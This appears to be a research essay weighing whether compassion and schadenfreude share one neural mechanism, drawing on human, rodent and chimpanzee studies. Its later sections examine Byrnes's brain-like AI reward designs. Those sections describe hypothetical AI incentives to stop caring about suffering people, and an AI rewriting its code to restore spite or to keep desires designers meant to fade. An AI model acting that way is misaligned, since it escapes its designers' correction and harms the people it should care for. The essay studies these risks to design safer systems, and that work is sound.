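It is doubtful whether the men felt any pleasure, because the evidence for it is their striatal activity, not any report of enjoying the pictures. That activity correlated with callous traits at 0.21, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.38. Decety and colleagues say in their discussion that striatal activity was associated with callousness but not with an antisocial life, although their results table lists an association with both.

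*Psychopathic traits modulate functional connectivity during pain perception and perspective-taking* gives further reason to doubt that striatal activity at the sight of others' pain reflects pleasure. It reports results from about 110 female prisoners, roughly a quarter of whom had high psychopathy scores. Across the whole sample, pictures of pain produced more activity than painless pictures in a cluster that extended from the frontal cortex into the insula, amygdala and striatum. Female prisoners in general are unlikely to enjoy seeing injured hands, so the striatum may instead respond to anything important.

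Findings on the insula are also inconsistent. *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits* describes research by Seara-Cardoso and colleagues in which callous traits were associated with weaker insula responses to others' imagined pain, while antisocial traits were associated with stronger brain responses. Among the prisoners Decety studied, both kinds of trait were associated with weaker insula responses. Two people with the same total psychopathy score could therefore respond differently, and comparing high scorers with low scorers would hide this.

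### People who seek out suffering

Sadists would be better subjects than psychopaths for testing the hypothesis, because sadists by definition enjoy others' suffering. Psychologists now distinguish sexual sadism, a psychiatric disorder, from "everyday sadism", the tendency to enjoy hurting people in ordinary life.

Everyday sadism is hard to separate from psychopathy. *Psychopathy and Sadism*, a systematic review, includes a 2025 study by Blötner and colleagues in which the two correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 after correction for measurement error. Sharing other people's feelings correlated with these traits at −0.64 to −0.76. If the correction is right, the questionnaires measure almost the same thing, and researchers can't use them to tell whether a sadist's enjoyment has a different source from a psychopath's callousness.

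Sadism questionnaires overlap with those for schadenfreude. Siamro and Jordan found correlations of about 0.5 between the two, but point out that one sadism scale includes the item "I enjoy seeing people hurt", which someone who merely gloats could agree with.

Sadists may also care less about their victims' feelings than one would expect. Siamro and Jordan cite research by David Chester and colleagues in which people high in everyday sadism tended to be aggressive whether the target looked distressed or happy. On Byrnes's account, the reward depends on what the target seems to feel, so hurting someone who stays cheerful should be disappointing. But the finding is about whom sadists hurt and doesn't show when they enjoyed it. Someone might well attack a cheerful person to make him miserable.

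Siamro and Jordan therefore also measured a narrower trait, the tendency to spoil other people's happiness and worsen their distress. People who scored high on it were more willing to hurt someone in an emotional state, even after controlling for everyday sadism. This trait seems closer to what the sign-reversal account describes, but the participants only imagined what they would do.

Unlike most of the people in this research, sexual sadists want the suffering itself. *Increased frontotemporal activation during pain observation in sexual sadism* (2012), by Carla Harenski and colleagues, starts from the finding that sexual sadists become physically aroused when they see others in pain. The researchers predicted that sadists would respond more strongly than other offenders in regions linked to sexual arousal and in regions linked to the unpleasantness of pain. This prediction is close to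 what sign reversal implies, whereas suppression would imply weaker responses in the pain regions.

PsyPost's *incarcerated men with sexual sadism show distinct anatomical brain traits* reports that Harenski found high activity at the temporoparietal junction when sadists looked at people in pain. People use this brain region to work out what others think and feel. The result fits Scheler's view of cruelty, but a shared code for pain would be stronger evidence for sign reversal.

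The study compared eight sadists with seven other sexual offenders. With groups that small, even a single planned comparison would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference were at least about 1.6 standard deviations, which is enormous for psychology. Sexual arousal is also an unusual kind of pleasure. A man who finds pain arousing doesn't need to regard the victim as an enemy, so we may learn little from his brain about how a fan reacts to a rival's injury.

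### When dementia weakens empathy

Behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia damages the front and sides of the brain and changes behaviour before it much affects memory. Patients may become tactless, impulsive and indifferent to others. *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, a systematic review, describes diminished empathy as part of a core social and emotional deficit. It also reports that patients with less concern for others had lost more tissue in areas including the orbitofrontal cortex and amygdala.

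Santamaría-García and colleagues write on OUPblog that patients with this dementia reported more schadenfreude than healthy people or patients with early Alzheimer's disease in every kind of situation tested. They also reported more envy. Both increases were associated with poorer performance on tests of empathy and self-control. The increase in schadenfreude is the opposite of what we would expect if compassion and gloating came from one circuit and the disease weakened all of it.

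The competing-responses account explains this most easily. With its earlier values, a simulated pain of −4 weighted at +0.5 and a separate pleasure of +3 give a reward of +1. If the disease reduces the weight to +0.1 and leaves the separate pleasure unchanged, the reward rises to +2.6, because sympathy offsets less of the pleasure.

Patients could also take plenty of pleasure in the situations without simulating anyone's feelings. Most people would think the men in two examples on OUPblog deserved what happened to them. One hits a dog with a stick and gets bitten, and the other spills wine on his own suit while mocking someone for being fat.

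There are two ways to defend the idea of a shared circuit. The disease may leave the simulation intact but make patients regard more people as enemies, as in the example of Ann and Ben. Or patients may feel no more pleasure than anyone else but admit to more of it, because they have lost the restraint that makes other people deny gloating. *Classifying Parkinson's Disease Patients With Syntactic and Socio-emotional Verbal Measures* describes the kind of task used in this research. People read sentences about characters' misfortunes and rate their own pleasure from 1 to 9, so a healthy person who feels a 5 can report a 2.

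Recording smiles would help to separate these explanations, although patients may also be worse at hiding a smile. Measuring patients' reactions to people they still love would be more useful. If they have lost sympathy for their own children and gained pleasure at strangers' misfortunes, a shift in whom they see as an enemy would not easily explain both changes.

### Children

Researchers can also ask whether compassion and gloating appear together as children grow up. Infants react to other people's crying, and children show recognisable concern for someone in distress by about age two.

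Signs of gloating may appear almost as early. *There Is No Joy like Malicious Joy* (Shamay-Tsoory, Ahronberg-Kirschenbaum and Bauminger-Zviely, 2014) reports home visits to 35 mothers, each with her own child of about three and another child the same age. The mother either read a story aloud to the other child on her lap or read aloud to herself. After two minutes she pretended to spill water on the book by accident. Her own child showed more pleasure, such as by smiling, jumping or clapping, when the spill interrupted the other child's story than when the mother had been reading to herself. The researchers saw signs of this in children as young as 24 months.

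The experiment shows that toddlers are glad when something unfair stops. Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues argue that the children weren't just pleased to be getting their mother back, because both spills made her equally available. The researchers concede, however, that only one spill ended the children's jealousy. A child could enjoy that relief without noticing whether the other child was upset.

Schindler, Körner and colleagues (2015), in *Causes and Consequences of Schadenfreude and Sympathy*, showed picture stories to 195 preschoolers. In one story, a girl climbs a tree to throw plums at her brother and falls out, either before or after hitting him. Four-year-olds reported both sympathy and schadenfreude.

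The two feelings didn't vary together. Children gloated slightly more when Sarah had succeeded in hitting her brother, but this made no difference to their sympathy. Average schadenfreude fell from 3.20 among four-year-olds to 2.59 among the oldest group, on a five-point scale, while sympathy stayed close to 3. Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues mention earlier work, apparently that of Steinbeis and Singer (2013), which found signs of schadenfreude at seven that decreased with age. Children may be learning to feel less schadenfreude or to hide it. Hiding it is plausible because children admitted to more schadenfreude in front of one of Schindler's two interviewers than the other.

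Children who thought an accident was more serious reported more sympathy and less schadenfreude, whereas Byrnes's formula predicts more schadenfreude. The children rated the accidents as only moderately bad, which weakens a reply Byrnes could make, that a serious accident overwhelms a small child. The effect was small, though, and some children may have rated an accident as minor because they enjoyed it.

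A further experiment looks much better for a friend-or-enemy switch. Schindler and colleagues asked 27 first-graders to name the classmate they would most like to sit beside and the one they would least like to sit beside. The children then heard stories in which a character drawn to resemble one of these classmates tried to do something nasty and came to grief. On a scale from 1 to 8, the feelings were almost mirror images:

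| Feeling | Liked classmate | Disliked classmate |
|---|---|---|
| Schadenfreude | 3.85 | 6.41 |
| Sympathy | 6.48 | 3.89 |

Afterwards 26 of the 27 children gave sweets to the liked classmate, and only 11 gave them to the disliked one.

A single variable that ranges from friend to enemy would produce this pattern, but so would two separate processes that both depend on liking. A child who has just said she is very sorry may also feel obliged to say she isn't pleased. The averages don't show whether the children who were sorriest for their friends were also the most pleased by their enemies' misfortunes. With 27 children, the researchers would have a good chance of finding a correlation only if it were about 0.5 or larger.

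### Drugs and training

In comparisons between people, some other difference could always explain the result. Changing one person's compassion and then measuring the same person's gloating avoids much of this problem.

The hormone oxytocin once seemed a promising way to test whether compassion and gloating share a process. Researchers had linked it to trust and empathy, and in 2009 Shamay-Tsoory's group reported that a nasal spray of it also increased envy and gloating. If oxytocin strengthens both sympathy and gloating, it might be acting on a circuit they share, or it might make people more attentive to others in general, which would intensify both reactions even if separate processes produced them. The finding is also weak evidence because researchers have since questioned how much oxytocin from a spray reaches the brain and how many of the early, small experiments would replicate.

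Compassion training of the kind Singer describes is harder to blind than a drug but easier to interpret. Byrnes would expect trainees to gloat less over a rival if the training taught them to see the rival as a friend, and more if it only strengthened the circuit. The informative cases would be trainees who became more compassionate towards friends but disliked their rival as much as before. If their pleasure at the rival's pain fell, stronger sympathy would seem to be competing with it. If the pleasure grew in step with their compassion, that would strongly support a common source.

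### The missing patient

The dementia results are the best evidence against the idea that compassion and schadenfreude come from one circuit that is stronger in some people than in others, and the children's results also count against it. Neither shows that people can enjoy another's suffering without simulating it. Nobody measured whether the dementia patients simulated the victims' feelings, and the victims had mostly behaved badly.

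The psychopathy and sadism studies did test for signs of simulation, but their results differ. A callous person's indifference to hurting people and a sadist's desire to hurt them may have different causes.

People born unable to feel pain would make a more revealing comparison, because they lack the component in dispute but still know what it is to be disappointed or embarrassed. Researchers could ask them how they would feel if a friend or a rival broke an arm, and how they would feel if the same person failed an exam. If gloating uses the same simulation as compassion, they should feel less distress than other people at a friend's broken arm and less pleasure at a rival's, but react normally to the failed exam. If they were less distressed by the friend's broken arm but enjoyed the rival's as much as other people do, their pleasure would have to come from something other than that simulation.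 The condition is very rare, so such a study would probably be as small as Harenski's.

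## What other animals show

Researchers can't choose where disease damages a human brain, but in rats and mice they can silence a chosen group of neurons for an hour and see what the animal stops doing. They could use this method to test whether helping and harming depend on the same cells, but only in animals that do both. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes writes that rats clearly help each other in flexible ways, but that he couldn't find evidence either way on whether they are flexibly spiteful towards rats they hate.

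He calls behaviour "flexible" if an animal learns it because of its results. Rats threaten and bite each other, but their genes largely specify those movements. His circuit issues rewards, so its effects should appear in behaviour that rats have no inborn tendency to perform, such as pressing a lever. He expects that evolution favoured flexible ways of hurting others as well as of helping them, but he allows that rodents may have only the compassionate half of the circuit.

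### Whom rats help

Rats seem to help the kinds of rat they have lived with. In *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014) put a rat in an arena with another rat trapped in a clear container, whose door opened only from the outside. They repeated this for an hour a day over 12 days. The free rats were all from a white strain, and the trapped rats were from either that strain or a black-and-white one.

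| Trapped rat | Free rat's experience | Free rats that learned to open the door |
|---|---|---|
| White cagemate | Had lived with it for two weeks | 6 of 8 |
| White stranger | Had lived with another white rat | 10 of 12 |
| Black-and-white stranger | Had never met the strain | 4 of 16 |
| Black-and-white cagemate | Had lived with it for two weeks | 5 of 7 |
| Black-and-white stranger | Had lived with another rat of that strain | 8 of 12 |
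| White stranger | Grew up among black-and-white rats | 1 of 8 |
| Black-and-white stranger | Grew up among black-and-white rats | 5 of 8 |

The groups are small, but the pattern is consistent. Two weeks with one black-and-white rat made most rats willing to free other black-and-white rats, and white rats that grew up without their own strain mostly didn't help rats of that strain. Byrnes would expect this if a predictor learns who is a friend and generalizes to similar individuals.

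It is less clear whether the free rats treated unfamiliar strains as enemies. Rats that didn't open the door fought more with the trapped rat once it was out, which suggests some hostility. But they spent less time near the container than the helpers did, and they should have stayed close if they found the other rat's distress rewarding. They were also less active while the door was shut, so they may have been anxious. Whether or not they were, their behavior looks more like a lack of sympathy than pleasure in the other rat's distress.

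Byrnes points out that even the helpers may not have simulated anything, because a rat might just find another rat's happy squeak rewarding. In 2025 several laboratories reported a finding that is harder to fit into his account. Mice groom an unconscious companion and pull at its mouth and tongue, which helps it wake sooner. An anaesthetised mouse shows no sign of displeasure, so the rescuer can hardly be reacting to how it seems to feel. Some helping in rodents therefore probably has a different source.

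### Another rat's pain in single neurons

Some neurons in rats respond both to the rat's own pain and to another rat's. Human brain scans couldn't show whether individual neurons do this. *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex* (Carrillo, Han and colleagues, 2019) reports recordings from the cingulate cortex while a rat watched another rat get shocks to its feet, while the observer felt the painful heat of a laser, and while it heard a tone it had learned to associate with shocks.

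Of the 84 neurons the researchers could follow throughout, 59 responded to the other rat's shocks. Of those 59, 28 also responded to the laser, and 25 of the 28 didn't respond to the frightening tone. The researchers then trained a program to estimate the strength of the other rat's shock from the neurons' activity. Without further training, its estimates also tracked the strength of the laser on the observer's own body (a correlation of 0.66). A program trained on the laser failed to track the other rat's shocks (0.13), unless the researchers used only the 11 suitable neurons that responded to both (0.60). So the two kinds of pain share a code, but many neurons that signal a rat's own pain aren't part of it.

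The region also affects what rats do. Carrillo and colleagues injected it with muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, in six rats and with salt water in eight. The muscimol group froze much less than the salt-water group when another rat got shocks, but just as much when they heard the tone.

These results support the first part of Byrnes's proposal fairly well. He guesses that the predictor that reads another's arousal from one's own concepts of feeling is in the medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex. Rats also need some experience of shocks before they react strongly to another rat's. Carrillo and colleagues suggest that a rat hears its own squeaks while it is in pain, and that similar squeaks from another rat later activate the same neurons, which is close to Byrnes's idea of learning from one's own feelings. But every event in the experiment was unpleasant, so some of the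 neurons may respond to arousal or importance rather than displeasure.

A second experiment from the same Amsterdam laboratory connects this region to avoiding harm to others. Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues (2020), in *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats*, let 24 rats choose between two levers that gave the same amount of food. Once a rat preferred one lever, pressing it also shocked a rat next door. Nine of the 24 clearly changed levers, using the old one between 25 and 80 per cent less. When the neighbour was shocked whichever lever the rat pressed, none of eight rats changed. In other groups, rats accepted one pellet instead of two to avoid shocking the neighbour, but not one instead of three. When the cingulate was silenced, rats no longer switched away from the shock lever.

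Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues don't claim that the rats were altruistic. The neighbour's reaction may have upset them or made them fear for their own safety, and rats will also change levers to avoid a loud noise or a bright light. Their behaviour is closer to what Singer calls empathic distress than to compassion. *Rat behavior and dopamine release are modulated by conspecific distress* describes a similar task, in which rats were slower and less willing to press a lever for sugar if it would shock another rat, but much more reluctant if it would shock themselves.

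Signals about another's pain travel from the cingulate to the nucleus accumbens, part of the reward circuitry. Smith, Asada and Malenka (2021), in *Anterior cingulate inputs to nucleus accumbens control the social transfer of pain*, found that a mouse became more sensitive to pain after briefly spending time with a mouse in pain, and less sensitive after meeting one on morphine. They used light to control the connections from the cingulate to the accumbens and found that both effects depended on these connections. In a summary of the work, Smith adds that catching another mouse's fear depends on a different connection, from the cingulate to the amygdala.

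In mice, a pathway into the nucleus accumbens helps transmit a companion's pain, which complicates the human evidence on gloating. Researchers took activity in the same region as a sign of satisfaction or hostility when men watched a cheat get shocks and when soccer fans watched a rival fan get them. But activity there doesn't by itself show whether an observer enjoys seeing another in pain.

Rein, Raymond and colleagues report that MDMA (ecstasy) increased the transfer of both pain and relief, even when they put it directly into the accumbens. In the last section's terms, MDMA seems to raise the overall strength *k* without changing the sign. If rodents enjoy a rival's pain through the same pathway, the drug should make them enjoy it more.

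### Mice that look for a fight

Mice learn to seek opportunities to attack. In *Hypothalamic control of male aggression-seeking behavior* (Falkner, Grosenick and colleagues, 2016), male mice could start a trial themselves to get access to a weaker male. Nothing was threatening them, and starting a trial isn't part of how mice instinctively fight. Sam Golden and colleagues reported in the same year that aggressive males came to prefer a place where they had met a smaller, subordinate male, while unaggressive males came to avoid it.

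These experiments show more flexible aggression than Byrnes had found in rats, but they don't show that the victim's suffering was the reward. A fight also gives a mouse the chance to bite, to win and to establish rank. It could seek a fight for any of these reasons even if its opponent's pain meant nothing to it or made the fight less attractive.

Some of the best evidence that attack can occur without any interest in suffering concerns a small brain area, the ventrolateral part of the ventromedial hypothalamus. According to *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression*, silencing it abolishes natural attacks between males, and activating it makes males attack females and even inanimate objects. Objects can't suffer, so the area can evidently start an attack when there is no feeling to represent, although a victim's reactions may still matter in an ordinary fight. *Aggression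 Unleashed* describes the same area as a regulator of aggression-seeking as well as of attack.

Wanting to fight may be partly separate from fighting. Minakuchi, Guthman and colleagues (2022) argue in *Independent inhibitory control mechanisms for aggressive motivation and action* that the brain restrains the two in different ways. A theory of gloating would also need to separate wanting to attack someone from wanting them to suffer.

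Byrnes's own theory offers another explanation for the mice's behaviour. Besides the compassion / spite circuit, he proposes a "drive to feel feared", in which another animal's fear or submission is rewarding. This drive depends on detecting the other's state in the same way, but it doesn't need a friend-enemy value to reverse the response. A mouse that seeks out a weaker male may be looking for submission, and the victim's pain may matter only because it helps produce submission.

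### Chimpanzees and thieves

Chimpanzees also harm others selectively. In experiments by Keith Jensen and colleagues (2007), a chimpanzee could knock food out of another's reach. Chimpanzees often did this when the other had stolen the food from them. They didn't do it more than usual when an experimenter had taken the food and given it to the other, although they had lost just as much. Jensen and colleagues concluded that chimpanzees are vengeful but not spiteful.

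"Chimpanzees are vengeful but not spiteful" uses "spiteful" to mean harming someone who merely has more. If spite is any motive to make another worse off, even at some loss to oneself, revenge on a thief could count as spite too. The experiment rules out a strong wish to spoil another's luck, at least in these chimpanzees.

The result fits Byrnes's idea that someone who harms us becomes an enemy. But a victim who doesn't care how the thief feels could still find the punishment satisfying because the thief loses the food, because the victim is angry, or because punishment discourages more theft.

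A later experiment comes closer to showing gloating, because the chimpanzees only watched. Natacha Mendes and colleagues (2018) had one person give chimpanzees food, another withhold it, and a third pretend to hit each of the first two. When the beating moved out of sight, the chimpanzees were more likely to push open a heavy door to keep watching if the victim was the person who had withheld food. They may have enjoyed seeing that person in pain, but they may also have wanted to know what would happen to someone who mattered to them. A control in which the same person is visibly comfortable behind the door would help distinguish between these explanations.

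### How to separate the fight from the suffering

To find out whether an animal enjoys a rival's suffering, an experimenter has to vary the suffering while keeping the fight and its result the same. The experimenter could let a mouse work for access to a weaker male, as in Falkner's task, and on some days give the weaker male a painkiller that leaves it able to move and submit normally. If the attacker works just as hard on those days, it isn't working for the victim's pain. If it works less, the victim's pain probably contributes to the reward, provided the drug hasn't made the victim calmer or less submissive.

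Another way to test for spite is to remove the fight altogether. Hernandez-Lallement's apparatus does this by keeping the two rats in separate compartments. But the experiment was a poor test, because the neighbours weren't known rivals and the shock came with the lever the rat already preferred, so a spiteful rat had little room to press it more. A better test would attach the shock to the less preferred lever, and compare the rat's choices when its neighbour is a cagemate with its choices when the neighbour has recently attacked it. If the rat shifted towards the shock lever only beside the attacker, that would be the flexible spite that Byrnes couldn't find.

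The rat might still want to weaken or frighten its rival. On some days, the experimenter could numb the rival's feet so that the same shock produces no squeaks or jumps. On other days, the experimenter could separate pain from weakness by giving the rival an injection that makes it limp without hurting it. A rat that wants its rival to suffer should prefer the lever only on the painful days, while a rat that wants an advantage should also prefer it on the limping days.

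Silencing the cingulate would then test the accounts of gloating against each other, much as a fake painkiller could in people. The rat's preference for the shock lever should disappear if the sign-reversal account is right, grow if sympathy competes with some other pleasure, and otherwise change little. But silencing might also stop the rat from noticing its rival's pain, which would reduce the preference on almost any account. The experimenter could check for this by testing whether the rat can still use another rat's squeaks as a signal that food is coming.

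Keysers and Gazzola (2023), in *Vicarious Emotions of Fear and Pain in Rodents*, point out that nobody can directly know how another's distress feels to a rodent. Experimenters can measure only whether the distress acts as a reward. Measuring dopamine could help, because *Neural signals implicated in the processing of appetitive and aversive events* reports that dopamine release in rats tracked an event's apparent value to them, not just its importance. If a rat's dopamine rose when a rival squeaked in pain, and the rat had no fight to win or anything else to gain, that would be good evidence that the rival's pain was rewarding.

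### Looking for the switch

No known group of neurons has met the requirements for Byrnes's switch. The neurons' activity would have to depend on whether the other animal is a friend or an enemy. Changing that activity would also have to reverse the effect of the other animal's distress, so that an animal that had avoided the distress began to seek it, while the neurons that represent the distress kept responding as before.

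The attack area in the medial hypothalamus is the most obvious candidate for the "enemy" side. Byrnes guessed the switch would be in this region, and he says an extremely negative value should cause an immediate attack. *Ventromedial Nucleus of the Hypothalamus Neurons Under the Magnifying Glass* reports that neurons in the attack area become more active when a male intruder arrives, and still more active as the encounter turns into an attack. With a female intruder, they become less active as mating approaches.

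But the alternative to fighting here is mating, not helping. *Female mouse tears contain an anti-aggression pheromone* describes an experiment in which researchers stimulated one type of cell in the area with increasing intensity. Weak stimulation made males mount other mice, stronger stimulation made them both mount and attack, and the strongest made them only attack. This variable runs from mating to fighting, so it isn't the one Byrnes needs, though the two might be related.

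The lateral septum, a region further forward, is a weaker candidate. In Neuroscience News' *Origins of "Rage" Identified in Brain*, Dayu Lin says her team believes it has the first evidence that this region directly turns aggression up or down in male mice. That would change how much a mouse attacks, not whether it finds another's distress good or bad.

Golden's group found that a single pathway can make an encounter attractive or unattractive, which is more like a change of sign. When they silenced a connection from the basal forebrain to the lateral habenula, a small region involved in disappointment and avoidance, aggressive mice lost their preference for the place where they had met the subordinate male. Activating the same connection made unaggressive mice prefer that place. But the mice were valuing the whole encounter, and the experiments don't show that the pathway receives any signal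 about what the other mouse feels.

Researchers could look for sign reversal directly by recording from the candidate switch and the cingulate neurons that respond to another's pain at the same time, while a rat watches first a cagemate and then a rival get the same shock. They could then stimulate the switch. If this made the rat press a lever to shock its own cagemate, and its cingulate neurons still responded to the cagemate's pain as strongly as before, that would be strong evidence for sign reversal. If those neurons stopped responding, the rat would more likely have lost its sympathy and be getting its reward from another source.

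## Whether compassion can be copied without gloating

Finding a friend-or-enemy switch in a rat would show that one mechanism can make another's pain either unpleasant or pleasant, but not that compassion needs the switch. Similarly, a reversible heat pump heats and cools with the same compressor, using a valve to set the direction, but a heat pump that only heats doesn't need the valve.

Compassion and gloating would be inseparable only if a mind given just compassion for friends came to gloat over enemies anyway, or if leaving out the gloating removed something that compassion depends on.

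### Copying a brain and writing a reward function

Whole brain emulation would mean scanning someone's brain in enough detail to run it as a computer program. An emulation of the basketball fan would gloat over a rival's injury whichever account of gloating is right, because it would include whatever makes her gloat. Its makers could copy that process without understanding it, but they couldn't remove it without knowing what to change. They would copy her gloating along with her compassion only because they didn't know how to leave it out.

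Steven Byrnes doesn't expect brain emulation to arrive in time to help with AI. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026), he calls asking an AI to invent it a long shot, since emulation might require injectable nanobots that record trillions of connections inside a living brain. He also thinks it would be hard to run an emulation without dangerous long-term changes to its personality.

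He wants to write a reward function instead. He studies "brain-like" AI, a hypothetical kind that learns from rewards the way he thinks the human brain does. Its programmers decide what produces a reward. He expects such an AI to be a "ruthless sociopath" by default, pursuing its rewards with no concern for human welfare. But people also learn from innate rewards, and some turn out kind and honest. Human social drives are therefore a working example of what he wants, while nobody has an example of a powerful mind whose makers chose its goals directly. He argues that if people can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AIs should be able to as well, and that if people can't, the situation is hopeless anyway.

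This is an argument for learning from human drives, not for copying all of them. Byrnes doesn't want an AI with teenage angst, bloodlust or a craving for status. If an AI resembled people in every respect, we could predict its behaviour from theirs, but once designers remove a drive, they need a theory of how the remaining ones work together. Byrnes thinks they will need that theory in any case, because an AI won't grow up with a human body, in a human community, at human speed.

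### What Byrnes would leave out

In January 2026, Byrnes wrote that he thinks schadenfreude and picking fights come from one circuit, compassion for friends comes from another, and the two can be separated. Designers could then turn the hostile circuit down, possibly to zero, and turn compassion up, possibly beyond the human range. He expected side effects, thought there might be ways around them, and considered the matter rather messy. He also warned that some other pairs of kind and unkind drives might be impossible to separate.

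In his *Notes*, he says that the two rewards directed at enemies, for seeing them suffer and for picking fights with them, "can and should be omitted" from AI. He admits in a footnote that calling his four social rewards "unified" exaggerates a bit. He suspects that different groups of cells in the hypothalamus produce the friend rewards and the enemy rewards, although they work in similar ways. He considers only sympathy and the wish for approval truly unified.

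That footnote matters more here than the recommendation. If Byrnes is right, designers who want compassion have no obvious need to copy the enemy group of cells, even if both groups share the signal about what another person feels.

Sympathy and the wish for approval are a better test of whether a shared mechanism makes two drives inseparable. Byrnes says they differ only in whether the other person is thinking about the observer. Yet he also says an AI could gain sympathy without a wish for approval by watching a lot of YouTube, presumably because the people in the videos aren't reacting to the AI. If he is right, designers can separate even these two drives by controlling what the AI experiences.

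In another footnote he says the "easy and obvious" way to omit the enemy rewards is to keep the friend-enemy value always positive, and that this may be a good idea. He thinks an AI without spite could still stand up to bullies, out of sympathy for their victims and by reasoning about what would stop them. He is more worried that leaving out any major human emotion could damage the AI's ability to simulate other people's feelings. In that case, he says, it might need some spite, at a very low level or only during training, unless designers could solve the problem without imitating the brain.

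### Three versions of the formula

Designers can stop a negative friend-enemy value from producing gloating in at least two ways. Suppose an AI's rewards follow r = *a* × *f* × *p* (arousal times friend-enemy value times the other's apparent pleasure), and it sees an enemy in pain. With the values used earlier for the basketball fan (*a* = 0.5, *f* = −0.8, *p* = −0.6), the unedited formula gives +0.24, a reward for gloating. If designers treat every negative *f* as zero, the AI gets no reward or punishment and is indifferent. If they ignore the sign of *f*, it gets −0.24, the same punishment as for a friend's pain.

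The edits also change the AI's incentive to see a suffering friend as an enemy. The last column shows how much the AI would gain if a friend's *f* fell from +0.8 to −0.8.

| Version | Enemy in pain (*p* = −0.6) | Enemy pleased (*p* = +0.6) | Gain from making a suffering friend an enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | +0.24 | −0.24 | 0.48 |
| Negative *f* set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Sign of *f* ignored | −0.24 | +0.24 | 0 |

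Setting negative values to zero halves the total gain from caring less about a suffering friend, but it doesn't reduce the gain from the first step. In all three versions, lowering the friend's value from 0.8 to 0.7 reduces the punishment by 0.03. An AI that changed its opinion of people in small steps would therefore have the same initial incentive to care less, and would lose that incentive only when it had stopped caring.

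Ignoring the sign of *f* removes the incentive to hate the friend, but not the incentive to become indifferent to him, since the punishment still disappears at *f* = 0. Strangely, it would also make the AI's compassion for someone fade as he went from friend to stranger, then return at full strength as he became a bitter enemy.

Ignoring the sign also weakens Byrnes's reply about bullies. Suppose a bully enjoys tormenting someone the AI regards as a friend. The bully's pleasure is +0.6, the victim's is −0.6, and both have values of size 0.8. The bully's pleasure gives the AI +0.24 and the victim's pain gives it −0.24, for a total of zero. If the AI stops the bullying, the victim's pain goes away but the bully is annoyed, with *p* = −0.2, and the total falls to −0.08. The AI therefore does slightly better by not intervening. If negative values count as zero instead, stopping the bullying improves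 the total from −0.24 to 0.

A mixed rule would avoid this problem by ignoring the sign of *f* when an enemy is in pain and treating *f* as zero when he is pleased. The AI would get −0.24 during the bullying and −0.08 after stopping it, so it would have reason both to protect the victim and to avoid hurting the bully more than necessary. People who pity an enemy's injuries but take no pleasure in his triumphs seem to follow something like this rule.

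Designers could prevent the AI from reclassifying anyone by fixing *f* at +0.8 for everybody. The AI could still escape sympathy in the other ways Byrnes lists. For example, if it came to see the sufferer as unimportant and *a* fell from 0.5 to 0.1, its punishment would shrink from −0.24 to about −0.05. Byrnes suggests making it rewarding to pay attention to people. This would discourage the AI from looking away, but it wouldn't help against wishful thinking about how they feel.

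### What an AI without spite might fail to notice

Byrnes worries about simulation because he thinks people learn to detect others' feelings from their own. An AI that had never hated anyone could not learn to detect hatred this way. If it met a man made miserable by hatred of his brother, it might not realise that he was miserable, and so feel no compassion for him.

The damage would probably be limited. The formula depends only on how pleased or displeased the man is, not on which emotion he has. If he also looks exhausted and complains that he can't sleep, the AI could recognise his displeasure from other unpleasant states it has had. Even people born unable to feel pain seem to respond somewhat to other people's pain, and pain is much more central to suffering than spite is.

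Byrnes suggests giving an AI spite only during training, which would let it learn what hatred is like before designers switched the spite off. But it would also learn to want its enemies to suffer. He says in *Social drives 1* that desires last only if they continue to predict rewards, so this one should fade once the suffering stopped being rewarding. I would still be reluctant to rely on this with a powerful AI, which could do a lot of harm before the desire faded, or take steps to keep it.

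Byrnes currently leans towards a workaround that doesn't require the AI to have the emotions itself. The AI would watch people for a long time and form concepts that help it predict their behaviour. Programmers would then look inside it for the concepts that correspond to human feelings, label them, and connect the labels to the reward function. An AI built this way could be pained by others' suffering without empathic simulation, since it wouldn't use its own feelings to represent anyone else's. Whether simulation also makes people capable of gloating would then not matter for copying compassion into the AI.

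Byrnes sees two problems with this method. It would work better with a detailed model of human emotions, which nobody has. The labels are also a problem, whether or not programmers keep updating them. If they keep supplying new labels, new technology will eventually create situations in which the labels no longer match what the programmers intended. If they stop, the old labels will gradually lose their meaning as the AI's understanding changes. For example, an AI might learn to recognise suffering from tears and groans, then invent an implant that prevents both without relieving pain. These are serious problems for copying compassion, but neither is a reason to include gloating.

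### Whether the enemy half would grow back

A reader of Byrnes's *Notes* suspected that whatever produces the friend half of his scheme is likely, by default, to produce the enemy half too, and that the two would be harder to separate in more capable systems. The reader based this on a view of minds as complex adaptive systems, in which cooperation and competition appear together at every scale, but didn't describe a mechanism.

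On Byrnes's theory, it is hard to see how an AI built with compassion but not gloating would learn to gloat. Learning changes what an AI desires, but not its reward function, which is part of its code. If an enemy's pain never produces a reward or leads to one, a desire for it shouldn't last.

A more plausible version of the reader's argument is that compassion for some people can produce hostility towards others, because an AI that cares about a child has a reason to oppose anyone who threatens the child. But an AI can want a kidnapper stopped without wanting him to suffer, in which case it should be just as satisfied if he falls asleep as if he breaks his leg. Parents might well prefer the broken leg, but they also have whatever makes humans gloat, so we can't infer from their reaction what compassion would do alone.

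Researchers could test the reader's claim on simple artificial agents that learn from rewards. Some agents would have the unedited formula, and others would have negative values of *f* set to zero. In the first stage, hurting a rival would win them resources. In the second, it would win them nothing and lose them a few resources. The edited agents should gradually stop hurting rivals, while the unedited agents should continue as long as the rival's displeasure was worth more to them than the lost resources. If the edited agents also continued long after they had had time to learn that it was useless, they would seem to have redeveloped gloating. Repeating the experiment with more capable agents would test whether compassion is harder to separate from gloating in them.

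An AI that could rewrite its own code might also restore the enemy setting deliberately. Byrnes thinks that an AI built to his plans would want to keep its motivations, but says he hasn't thought about this very carefully. A compassionate AI would have no obvious reason to want to enjoy others' suffering, but it might want people to believe that it would retaliate.

### Anger and bargaining

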